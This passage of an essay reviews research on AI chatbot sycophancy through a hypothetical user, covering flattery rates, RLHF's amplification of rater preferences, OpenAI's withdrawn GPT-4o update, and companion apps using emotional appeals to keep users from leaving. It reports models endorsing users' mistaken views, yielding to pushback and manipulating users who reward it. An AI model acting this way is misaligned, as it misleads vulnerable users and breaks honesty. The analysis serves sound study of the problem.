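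In July 2026, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*. In the passages that Simanaitis (2026) quotes in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, Meng argues that highly rated comments and expert answers may not resemble real social life, in which people flatter one another too. In their reply, the researchers concede that no single baseline fits, because people use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose strangers with no stake in the quarrel because many users take AI to be neutral, and their findings held when they used paid online workers instead. They leave open whether friends and relatives would flatter more or less than strangers.

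That open question is the important one for a confidant. Ruth's sister loves her and so might be kinder than a forum, but she also has to face Ruth's husband at Christmas and would worry about her niece in the car. ELEPHANT predicts that such ties restrain flattery, because a friend may consider how advice affects everyone involved. None of these studies measured what friends say.

### Flattery in ordinary use

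Researchers picked many of these prompts because agreement would be inappropriate, so the results don't measure how often flattery occurs in everyday use. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million real conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them for unique users, and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

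Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, and 25% of those were sycophantic, compared with 9% of conversations overall. About a third of all sycophantic conversations were therefore about relationships. In some of these, Claude agreed outright that the other party was in the wrong, and in others it helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness because they had asked it to.

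Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18%) as when they did not (9%). Anthropic suggests that this helps explain the rate for relationships, where users pushed back in 21% of conversations, against an average of 15% in other areas. But the extra pushback can explain very little by itself. If pushback adds nine percentage points in every area, six more conversations with pushback per hundred would raise the overall rate by only about half a point, and the rate for relationships is 16 points above the average. Pushback might have a stronger effect in quarrels, or, as Anthropic also suggests, Claude may give way more easily when it has heard only one side. It is also unclear whether pushback causes the sycophancy, since a user may push back because the conversation is already difficult.

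The grader was also a Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. It assessed Claude's willingness to disagree, hold a position when challenged, keep praise in proportion and speak frankly. Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of its decisions by hand, using conversations that users had agreed to share. A model from the same family may overlook habits it shares, which would make the 9% figure too low, though it could also have flagged kindness that a therapist would approve of. The grader could detect that Claude had called someone's boyfriend manipulative on thin evidence, but it could not determine whether the boyfriend was manipulative.

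The 9% is compatible with the much higher figures from the *Science* paper. Anthropic asked whether a conversation contained excessive agreement, while Cheng and colleagues asked whether a reply endorsed an action. Endorsement is often fine, as it may be when someone asks whether to apply for a better job. The relevant rate for Ruth is probably nearer the 25% for relationships, or higher, since her message concerns a marriage and she has already settled on a plan.

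### Newer models and the apps people use

Most researchers test models through an API, a connection that lets a programmer send prompts directly to the model. Ruth would use an app, where the company may add instructions, safety filters and memory. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four models both ways with prompts from ELEPHANT, using only forum posts whose authors were in the wrong and pairs of opposing accounts. Combining the four types of sycophancy gives these rates:

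| Model | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

For three of the four products, the public gets more flattery than researchers usually measure. The behaviour with the largest gap varied by product. Claude's app softened its criticism 31 percentage points more often than the API version did, while ChatGPT's app was 30 points more likely to accept the user's framing. Ruth may still notice softened criticism, but if the chatbot accepts that her husband is the problem, it may not criticise her at all.

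DeepSeek's app judged both parties to a quarrel not at fault in 43% of pairs, and its API version did so in 82.3%. Klem and Peters suggest that Chinese norms of social harmony might favour consistent verdicts. Culture alone can't explain the difference between the two versions, since the same company built both. Instructions added to the app might explain it, but the researchers could not see them.

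These rates have no human comparison, and GPT-4o again scored everything except the moral type. Even so, they give little reason to think flattery disappeared with the models of 2025. DeepSeek's previous model, V3, cleared both parties in 65% of pairs in the original benchmark, less often than its successor did through the API. A model's training may matter more than its age. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short student project, found less moral sycophancy in DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before answering.

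### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

After measuring the models, Cheng and colleagues ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes described on a forum, where readers had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight exchanges with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

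The table gives the estimated effect of agreement, compared with disapproval, in points on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair | Rated quality of reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, "AI" or "human" reply (801) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
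| Real conflict, live chat (800) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Willingness to repair covered apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. People's answers shifted less when the conflict was their own, perhaps because they already had firm views about it. The messages showed a similar pattern, with 75% of participants who had read disapproval apologising or admitting fault, compared with 50% of those who had read agreement. This may be partly because sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view.

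Agreement also raised participants' trust in the chatbot. In the live chat, participants whose chatbot agreed with them rated its competence 8% higher and its integrity 9% higher than those whose chatbot disapproved. A warmer tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made no detectable difference to these either, but they trusted the reply less and were less keen to return than when they thought a person had written it. People who considered the adviser objective were swayed more.

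These experiments support the claim that users reward agreement, but they compared agreement only with disapproval. Of the four replies to Ruth, the researchers tested something close to the flattering and condemning ones, but not the accepting one. Participants may have disliked being told off more than they enjoyed being told they were right. Cheng and colleagues report that they had no neutral condition, partly because participants often read neutral replies as approval. That reading would comfort someone who chose a chatbot to escape judgement, and it would mean that a model could spare her condemnation without telling her anything false.

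Users' preference for flattery is also weaker than flattery's effect on their judgement. In the live chat, people whose chatbot disapproved of their behaviour in a real conflict rated its replies less than half a point lower, on a seven-point scale, than people whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour.

### Choosing among three chatbots

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues added a neutral option. Each of 500 Americans described a personal situation and had three exchanges about it with each of three chatbots, all running on GPT-4o. One chatbot affirmed their views, one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and one questioned their reasoning. The chatbots had only letters for names and appeared in random order. Participants then picked the one they most wanted to continue talking to.

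The affirming chatbot received 54.6% of choices, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging chatbot more often said that theirs gave the most objective advice. People could apparently recognise objectivity and still prefer a chatbot for other reasons. In the same team's earlier studies, repeated conversations with an affirming chatbot lowered satisfaction with human company.

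However, almost half the participants chose one of the other two chatbots, and everyone had only three exchanges with each before choosing. A test lasting a few minutes might favour whichever chatbot is most pleasant at first, and the appeal of agreement could fade or grow over a month.

Another problem with the neutral chatbot is that, after GPT-4o wrote each reply, the researchers used a second step to remove any validating or affirming language. All three chatbots had the same instructions on tone, but none combined validation with challenge as Ruth's therapist did. Many participants gave feeling understood as their reason, so some might have preferred a chatbot that did both to one that agreed with everything. The study shows that affirmation beats neutrality without validation, but it can't separate the appeal of hearing that one's feelings make sense from the appeal of hearing that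 one is right.

### Users who dislike flattery

Many people complain about flattering chatbots. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, written in the second half of 2025. Some users were infuriated by answers that opened with praise for the question. One tested ChatGPT with deliberately weak business ideas, and it supported all of them. Others told it to challenge their reasoning, learned to skip the compliments, or moved to another company's model. One user with health anxiety described asking for figures about illnesses, which ChatGPT supplied without question, and becoming increasingly anxious.

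Positive and negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour were about equally common on the forum, at 9.96% and 9.46% of the discussion by the researchers' estimate. These figures are rough counts of emotional words in posts the researchers found by searching for terms related to flattery, so they don't show what share of users dislikes it. Some defenders cited Carl Rogers's idea of unconditional positive regard. Rogers didn't mean agreeing with everything, but an agreeable chatbot may be the closest thing to acceptance that some of these users have experienced.

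Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, suggest that people object to flattery when it is obvious. They had 224 Americans discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either shifted towards the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and that was either full of praise or neutral in tone. When the chatbot was full of praise, participants rated it less authentic if it agreed with them than if it stayed balanced (3.55 against 4.03 on a seven-point scale). When its tone was neutral, they rated it more authentic if it agreed (4.09 against 3.71). Participants trusted the chatbot more when it seemed authentic.

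The result is tentative because the pattern only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.033) and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbot 4.97 for how complimentary it was and the neutral one 4.81. Opinions about cars also carry less shame than drinking does. But praise also gave people a stronger sense of human contact, which was associated with more trust.

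Still, the result would explain how users can complain about flattery on a forum and choose it in an experiment. Many of the complaints are about gushing, but a chatbot can agree with a user without gushing. According to Stanford University, the models in the *Science* paper rarely wrote that a user was "right" and tended to express support in neutral, academic-sounding language. Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as objective, fair or honest. Ruth might roll her eyes if her chatbot called her a devoted mother, but if it observed that sustained criticism from a partner is a recognised source of stress, she might take this as an independent opinion of her marriage.

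People can detect sycophancy when a questionnaire asks about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) asked users to rate chatbots for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Users rated chatbots designed to be sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations higher overall on these traits than restrained ones. Higher ratings for excitement went with a better opinion of the chatbot, but higher ratings for obsequiousness did not. A company that removed only the obsequiousness would probably please its critics while leaving the uncritical agreement in place.

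### Whether stigma strengthens the preference

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people who expect stigma also like being agreed with, or like it more than others do. This part of the argument is therefore inferred from studies of other questions.

Some of that evidence is suggestive. Hobbs and colleagues surveyed mostly LGBTQ+ respondents, some of whom dismissed chatbots as "pandering" or "too pro-me", and one worried that a chatbot would never question the user's behaviour. Others valued its agreeableness, often because they had nobody else like that to turn to. Noshin and colleagues likewise found that users who sought affirmation were often isolated, dealing with trauma or low in self-esteem. In *I am here for you* (2025), adolescents' choice of chatbot style was associated with their anxiety and the quality of their family and peer relationships, but the styles differed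 in how personal the chatbot's manner was, not in how much it agreed. Loneliness and stigma often occur together, but stigma can also affect people who aren't isolated. Ruth has a husband, a sister and colleagues, but is afraid to tell any of them.

The large experiments offer no evidence that stigma strengthens the preference for agreement. Cheng and colleagues checked whether personality, demographics or attitudes to AI changed how much people preferred agreement, and none did. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the preference did not differ detectably across the topics people chose to discuss, but they did not sort the topics by how shameful they were. Neither team reports measuring anticipated stigma or self-stigma. If nearly everyone likes agreement, people who fear judgement presumably do too, so the argument does not depend on an extra effect of stigma.

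In theory, stigma could either strengthen or weaken users' liking for flattery. Someone who expects condemnation everywhere may find agreement a greater relief than other people do. But self-stigma could make praise hard to believe. In the early 1990s, the psychologist William Swann found that people with a low opinion of themselves often preferred a partner who shared that opinion to one who thought well of them. If Ruth is convinced that she is a bad mother, she may take the flattering reply only as a sign that the chatbot hasn't understood. She might prefer the accepting reply, in which the chatbot asks how much she drinks and takes her answer seriously.

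Researchers could test this with mostly existing methods. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), participants recalled a recent emotional experience, rated AI and human listeners on non-judgement, confidentiality, emotional support and quality of advice, and then chose between the two. A similar study could measure how much stigma people expect from revealing a particular secret, then let them choose between a chatbot that flatters them, one that stays neutral, and one that validates their feelings but questions their plans.

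A study of whether expecting stigma makes people more likely to choose a flattering chatbot would have to be fairly large. If 55% of people who expect little stigma would choose the flattering chatbot, and 65% of those who expect a lot, the study would need about 375 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The total of 750 is one and a half times Ibrahim and colleagues' whole sample. Participants would also have to be willing to share a real secret, and the people with the most to fear are the least likely to volunteer.

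## How user approval reaches training and business decisions

In the experiments so far, people moderately preferred agreement to the alternatives. Even a moderate preference can shape products, because training can magnify a slight preference in people's ratings, and a company that earns money from returning customers has a reason to give them what they like. Ruth adds to the ratings when she presses the thumbs-up button under a reply, and to the company's revenue when she renews her subscription.

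### From paired replies to a chatbot's habits

Developers call the usual procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one. The reward model learns from many thousands of such choices to give any reply a score, or reward. The Bradley–Terry formula usually links these rewards to the raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

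Here rA and rB are the rewards of the two replies. Equal rewards predict that raters will split evenly, and a larger gap predicts a more uneven split.

The developer then adjusts the chatbot so that it writes replies with higher rewards. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from the original model, because a chatbot that pursued rewards alone could end up exploiting flaws in the reward model. As Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the ideal result has a simple form:

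π ∝ π0 exp(r/β)

The original model gives a reply with probability π0, and the trained model gives it with a probability π proportional to the right-hand side. β is the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β means harder optimisation. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter for the inverse of this quantity.)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give Ruth the flattering reply and the accepting one, and 60% of raters prefer the flattering one. The gap in reward is then ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. After training, the odds of the flattering reply are exp(0.41/β), or 1.5^(1/β). At β = 0.5 the odds are 2.25 to 1, so the model chooses the flattering reply over the accepting one 69% of the time. At β = 0.1 the odds are about 58 to 1, and it does so 98% of the time.

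| Raters who prefer the flattering reply | Gap in reward | Share after training, β = 0.5 | Share after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 69% | 98% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 60% | 88% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 45% | −0.20 | 40% | 12% |

The procedure is working as designed. It optimises for a high average reward rather than for reproducing the raters' disagreements, and giving the more popular reply nearly every time pleases the most raters. In the last row, where a small majority dislikes flattery, the same process discourages it.

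A minority of raters can shift a chatbot towards flattery. If one fifth of raters prefer the flattering reply 75% of the time and the rest are indifferent, the overall preference is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 50% = 55%. At β = 0.1, the chatbot then flatters all users 88% of the time, including those who are indifferent to flattery. A chatbot that can tell its users apart may treat them differently. Marcus Williams and colleagues (2025) trained models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate the few who rewarded manipulation while treating the others properly.

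The example is simplified, since a real chatbot has countless possible replies. The result also depends on how often the original model gave the flattering reply. If it did so only once in a thousand times, the same training at β = 0.1 with a 60% preference would raise that to about 5%. The value of β also means little by itself, because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards.

Most importantly, the example omits that companies combine several rewards, including ones for correctness and safety, and that some raters are experts. Suppose clinicians' ratings lower the flattering reply's reward by 0.5 because it encourages Ruth to stop drinking without a doctor. That more than cancels its 0.41 advantage, and at β = 0.1 the flattering share falls to 28%. If the developer later halves the weight of the clinicians' ratings, the share rises to 83%. A company could therefore make its chatbot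 much more flattering without intending to, by changing how it weights the rewards.

### What raters reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provides the early evidence that raters favour agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 describe how replies differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, in 15,000 pairs that crowdworkers had compared for Anthropic. Other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply raters preferred. But no feature changed a reply's chances of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, and raters also rewarded truthfulness.

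Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, an early chatbot, on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison favoured the persuasive replies, because the researchers had picked each one from 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections gave no reasons. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, although on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. This suggests that a reply telling Ruth why stopping suddenly can cause a seizure is much more likely to score well with a reward model than one that only tells her not to.

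Optimising against that reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became less common, but some kinds increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The model was already sycophantic before that stage, so its earlier training must have contributed too.

A Meta study weakens the simplest version of the story. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counted agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim didn't warrant it. It examined three sets of human ratings: the Anthropic comparisons, votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, which draws on raters in five countries. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. Where they differed, raters picked the more agreeable one about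 59% of the time in the Anthropic and Chatbot Arena data, close to the invented 60%, but only 52% in Community Alignment. Much of that preference was for replies that agreed with users who were right.

Ruth's message resembles a narrower class of messages, in which the user makes an unjustified claim about morals or other people. For these messages, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 points more often in the Anthropic data, and 2.3 points less often in Community Alignment. So who rates the replies, and what instructions they get, can determine whether training pushes towards flattery or away from it.

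One possible reason, Shapira and colleagues conjecture, is that ratings favour agreement most when people rate replies to their own messages, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the reply that shares it. The Chatbot Arena data are consistent with this, since visitors vote on replies to their own questions, but the three datasets differ in many other ways. If the conjecture is right, Ruth's thumbs-up is a riskier guide than the opinion of a stranger who reads the same exchange, because the stranger has no stake in whether her husband is to blame.

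Shapira and colleagues also measured bias towards agreement in publicly available reward models. They used factual questions in which the user suggested or defended a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. The agreeing replies earned a higher average reward on 30% to 40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring reply from larger batches made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. Optimising a chatbot against these reward models would therefore make it more sycophantic about some mistakes but less so about most.

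Their mathematics also explains why a few emphatic raters can matter. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing reply 55% of the time in each of nine comparisons, but reject it 90% of the time in a tenth. Each of the nine adds 0.20 to the agreeing reply's lead in reward, 1.8 in total, but the tenth subtracts 2.2, so agreeing replies have a lower reward on average. Under light optimisation the chatbot would then agree less often, though harder optimisation could reverse this by favouring the few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards.

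### The GPT-4o update

The clearest example of how seeking user approval can go wrong in a product is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

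OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and recent data, and had added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The same mechanism operates in the example where the developer halves the weight of the clinicians' ratings.

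User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for sycophancy that could have supported their impression. OpenAI writes that it launched the update because of the positive signals from users and that this was "the wrong call". It committed to start testing for sycophancy and to block releases over such problems even when trial users are happy.

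This is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. It contains no figures and doesn't cover revenue. OpenAI also did not report what would have happened if it had removed only the thumbs-up reward. The account is good evidence that user approval influenced both the training and the launch, but it can't establish how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it might not help Ruth, who could be satisfied with her chatbot for a year while her drinking got worse.

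### Warmth without ratings

A developer can also make a chatbot more sycophantic without asking users what they like. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning or facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models questions with checkable answers on subjects such as medicine and conspiracy theories.

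The warm models' error rates were on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. (The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, but its averages for the four question sets range from 4.9 to 8.6.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. Ruth does both when she writes that she is ashamed and that she can safely stop on her own. Three of the models also went through the same training with cold, terse replies and did about as well as before or better, so retraining alone didn't cause the extra errors.

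The researchers' warm style included empathy, informal language and validating language, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a kind tone from that of telling people that they make sense. It shows that a company trying to make its chatbot friendlier could make it less truthful, especially with people who are upset, but not that the accepting reply to Ruth, or her therapist's mixture of validation and challenge, must reduce accuracy.

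Replacing human raters with a language model doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write marking schemes for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The scheme for social harmony favoured replies that avoid contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on 20 such schemes, one at a time, agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 37.9% after training with a neutral scheme. The increase was small, and the researchers had searched for qualities likely to produce it. Among schemes for 20 randomly chosen qualities, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

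### What a returning customer is worth

Companies also have commercial reasons to care what users like, though these vary with how they charge. Suppose a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month and 10% of subscribers cancel each month. The average subscriber then stays for 1/0.10 = 10 months and pays $200. If making the chatbot more agreeable cut cancellations to 8%, the average stay would rise to 12.5 months and the total paid to $250.

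But the company pays for the computing power behind every message. If serving a subscriber costs $5 a month, the company keeps $150 of the $200. If the agreeable chatbot also led people to talk twice as much, raising the cost to $10 a month, the company would keep only $125 of the $250. A company that charges a flat fee wants customers to renew but may prefer that they chat less, while one that sells advertising or charges for extras earns more the longer they chat.

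Stronger evidence that agreement keeps customers would have to come from actual renewals. The greater willingness to return in the last section's live-chat experiment was only what participants said after one conversation, and none of them were paying.

Memory features may do more than flattery to keep customers. Familiarity that grew out of personalised replies was one of the main sources of trust for the frequent users Volpato and colleagues interviewed. If Ruth switched to another company's chatbot, she would have to explain her marriage and her drinking again.

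Memory can also increase agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages designed to invite undeserved agreement, with or without a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message. The profile raised undeserved agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and the effect weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message. Even without a profile, the models wrongly agreed with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% from users who seemed open to it. Ruth probably belongs in the first group, because she announces her plan instead of asking about it.

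The users in that study were invented, and their profiles were tidier than real memories. OpenAI reports that memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but says it has no evidence of a broad effect. A company could have built memory simply because it is useful. For example, if Ruth once mentioned that her hands shook after a day without wine, a chatbot that remembered this could bring it up when she told it her plan for the weekend.

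### Companions that object to goodbyes

Companion apps depend most directly on attachment. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, point out that these apps make money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases, all of which benefit when people stay longer. They examined how six apps responded when a user said goodbye. De Freitas told Harvard Gazette (2025), in *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’*, that such an app is "tempted to leverage" that moment. The paper's abstract describes 1,200 real farewells, but GPT-4o played the users. After four exchanges, the researchers sent a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the reply.

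On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional appeals to keep the user from leaving, such as suggesting that it was too early to go or that the companion would suffer. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes well-being and belongs to a company with a legally stated public purpose, produced none.

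The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 adults who had chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and sent a goodbye. People stayed for another 16 seconds on average if the companion replied with an ordinary farewell, and 98 seconds if it said it wanted to say one more thing. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages. The time rose about sixfold, an increase of 82 seconds.

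Some people stayed out of curiosity and others stayed to send angry replies, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. In three quarters of the continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of approval. The study is also limited as evidence about flattery, because a companion that begs Ruth to stay is resisting what she has just said she wants to do, rather than agreeing with her.

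The audit also doesn't prove that anyone designed these replies to raise revenue. De Freitas and colleagues infer that the replies are part of the apps' default behaviour because they appeared after so few messages. But Character.AI offers millions of user-written characters, and some may be possessive by their creators' choice. Language models are also trained on a great deal of fiction in which lovers beg each other not to go, which could lead to similar replies. Showing that a company acted on its incentive would take evidence such as an internal experiment on retention, a reward for longer sessions, or a record of staff choosing the clingier version. A company that noticed the pattern and kept it because it worked would be responsible too, but showing this would also require evidence of what its staff knew.

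### When companies take a favourite away

Users' attachment to a chatbot can make it hard for a company to change it. De Freitas and colleagues recount that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic role-play. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o from the menu. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, despite further protests.

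OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic April update months before it restored GPT-4o, and people gave other reasons for missing the model, including its warmth and the way it fitted into their work. The restoration therefore doesn't prove that flattery sells. Users' reaction does give a company a reason to keep a familiar personality, whether or not it is sycophantic. But OpenAI eventually decided to retire the model, which shows that it was prepared to disappoint attached users, including some who paid.

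### Reasons for a company not to flatter

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) states that the company's goal "isn't to hold people's attention" and that GPT-5 improved on sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance. The only figure it gives, a reduction of more than 25% in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, concerns mental health emergencies. Neither a stated goal nor an incentive proves whether a company exploits its users. In early 2026, OpenAI began showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users, which gives it more reason to want their time than it had when it stated that goal.

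Losing users' trust hurts a company, but mainly when users notice what is happening. In another experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 adults a companion's reply to a goodbye and asked how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after "I exist solely for you" and 74 after a reply in which the companion grabbed the user by the arm. After the promise of one more thing, it was 43, no higher than after the neutral reply. The tactic that had held people longest was therefore among those that did the app least harm. Something similar may apply to flattery, since people complain about gushing more than about quiet agreement, and the flattery that users objected to in GPT-4o's April update was hard to miss.

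Lawsuits and regulators put a different kind of pressure on companies. Families have sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the deaths of teenagers who had confided in their chatbots, and in September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain, among other things, how they make money from engagement with companion chatbots. Such cases make it expensive for a company to ignore a user in crisis, but they are less likely to deter the ordinary flattery that Ruth might receive. If the chatbot sided with her against her husband and the marriage ended two years later, she might not suspect its replies, and if she did, she would struggle to show that they were the cause.

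Professional customers have the simplest reason to dislike sycophancy. A programmer wants to know when code is wrong, and a hospital can't use a model that gives way whenever a doctor disagrees. An early version of Claude wrongly admitted to mistakes on 98% of the questions where Sharma and colleagues challenged it, which would make it unsuitable for such work. If a company sells the same model to businesses and the public, people like Ruth may therefore get some of the benefit. Companion apps have few professional customers, so their makers lack this commercial reason to limit sycophancy.

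Even when businesses buy the model, their standards may not protect Ruth. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model on the knowledge test. A business that relied on those tests could buy a warm model without noticing anything wrong. The company can also adjust its public app separately from the version it sells to programmers. In the last section's comparison, three of the four apps were more flattering than the versions sold to programmers.

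## How relief can turn into unhealthy reliance

The last step in the argument is that repeated use becomes unhealthy reliance. This could happen to Ruth in at least three ways. The relief of talking to a machine could reward her for avoiding people, so she never tests her fear of them. A satisfying conversation with the machine could leave her not wanting to have the same one with a person. And being understood without effort could make her friends seem like hard work.

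### A fear that never gets tested

In 1947 the psychologist Hobart Mowrer explained why fears can outlast any danger. When people avoid what they fear, their anxiety drops, and this relief rewards the avoidance. They also never find out whether anything bad would have happened. Suppose Ruth thinks about telling her husband and starts to feel sick. She opens the chatbot instead, and ten minutes later she feels better. That makes her a little more likely to open it the next time she thinks of telling him, but she still expects the same reaction from him. Eventually, she may turn to the chatbot without first considering telling him.

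Relief is enough for this to happen, even if the chatbot never flatters the user. If this account is right, the people who most fear judgement should come to rely on chatbots most, and their fear should not lessen as they do. Confiding in a person who responds decently should weaken the habit.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* reports two experiments in which people who talked to a stranger found human listeners less judgemental than they had expected, by about one standard deviation. Participants first said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to text with one or the other for five minutes. Those who preferred the AI had expected a stranger to be much more judgemental than an AI, while those who preferred a stranger had expected no difference.

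The conversation also affected whom they wanted to talk to next time. Among those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% chose an AI for a future conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The paper presents this as evidence that using AI makes people want more of it. But the group sizes implied by its statistics suggest that most of the gap came from the conversations with strangers. The share wanting an AI was already about 68% in the AI group before the five-minute conversation, so it hardly changed, while in the stranger group it fell from about 62% to 45.5%.

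So a single exchange with a person can correct much of the fear of being judged. However, the strangers had been told to be supportive, and participants did not have to see them again. Participants found them no more supportive than expected, and those who had asked for a human found them less supportive than they had hoped. Someone who tests her fear of judgement may therefore get little help even if nobody condemns her.

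There is less evidence that the people who most fear judgement become the most reliant. Among users of the support chatbot Ash, those who mentioned shame had, if anything, slightly fewer sessions than others. The longer chatbot trials report loneliness, mood and attachment, but not whether people's fear of judgement changed.

### Having talked enough

A good talk with anyone can leave a person feeling done with a subject for now. If Ruth has spent an hour talking to a chatbot about her marriage, she may have nothing left that she wants to say to her sister on Sunday. This could happen even to people who don't fear being judged. They would then talk to other people less about the problem, especially if the chatbot is good at making them feel understood.

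The first three studies by Ibrahim and colleagues tested parts of this idea. In Study 1, 228 Americans described a personal situation and rated how much different kinds of support from someone close to them or from an AI would matter. They wanted more understanding and care from the person than from the AI (by 0.77 standard deviations), and more validation and recognition of their strengths (by 0.64). They wanted practical information about equally from both.

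In Study 2, 391 people discussed their situation with a chatbot that either affirmed their views or stayed neutral. The affirming chatbot scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for understanding and care and 0.73 higher for validation and recognition, but no higher for information. So it gave people more of what those in Study 1 had mainly wanted from friends and family.

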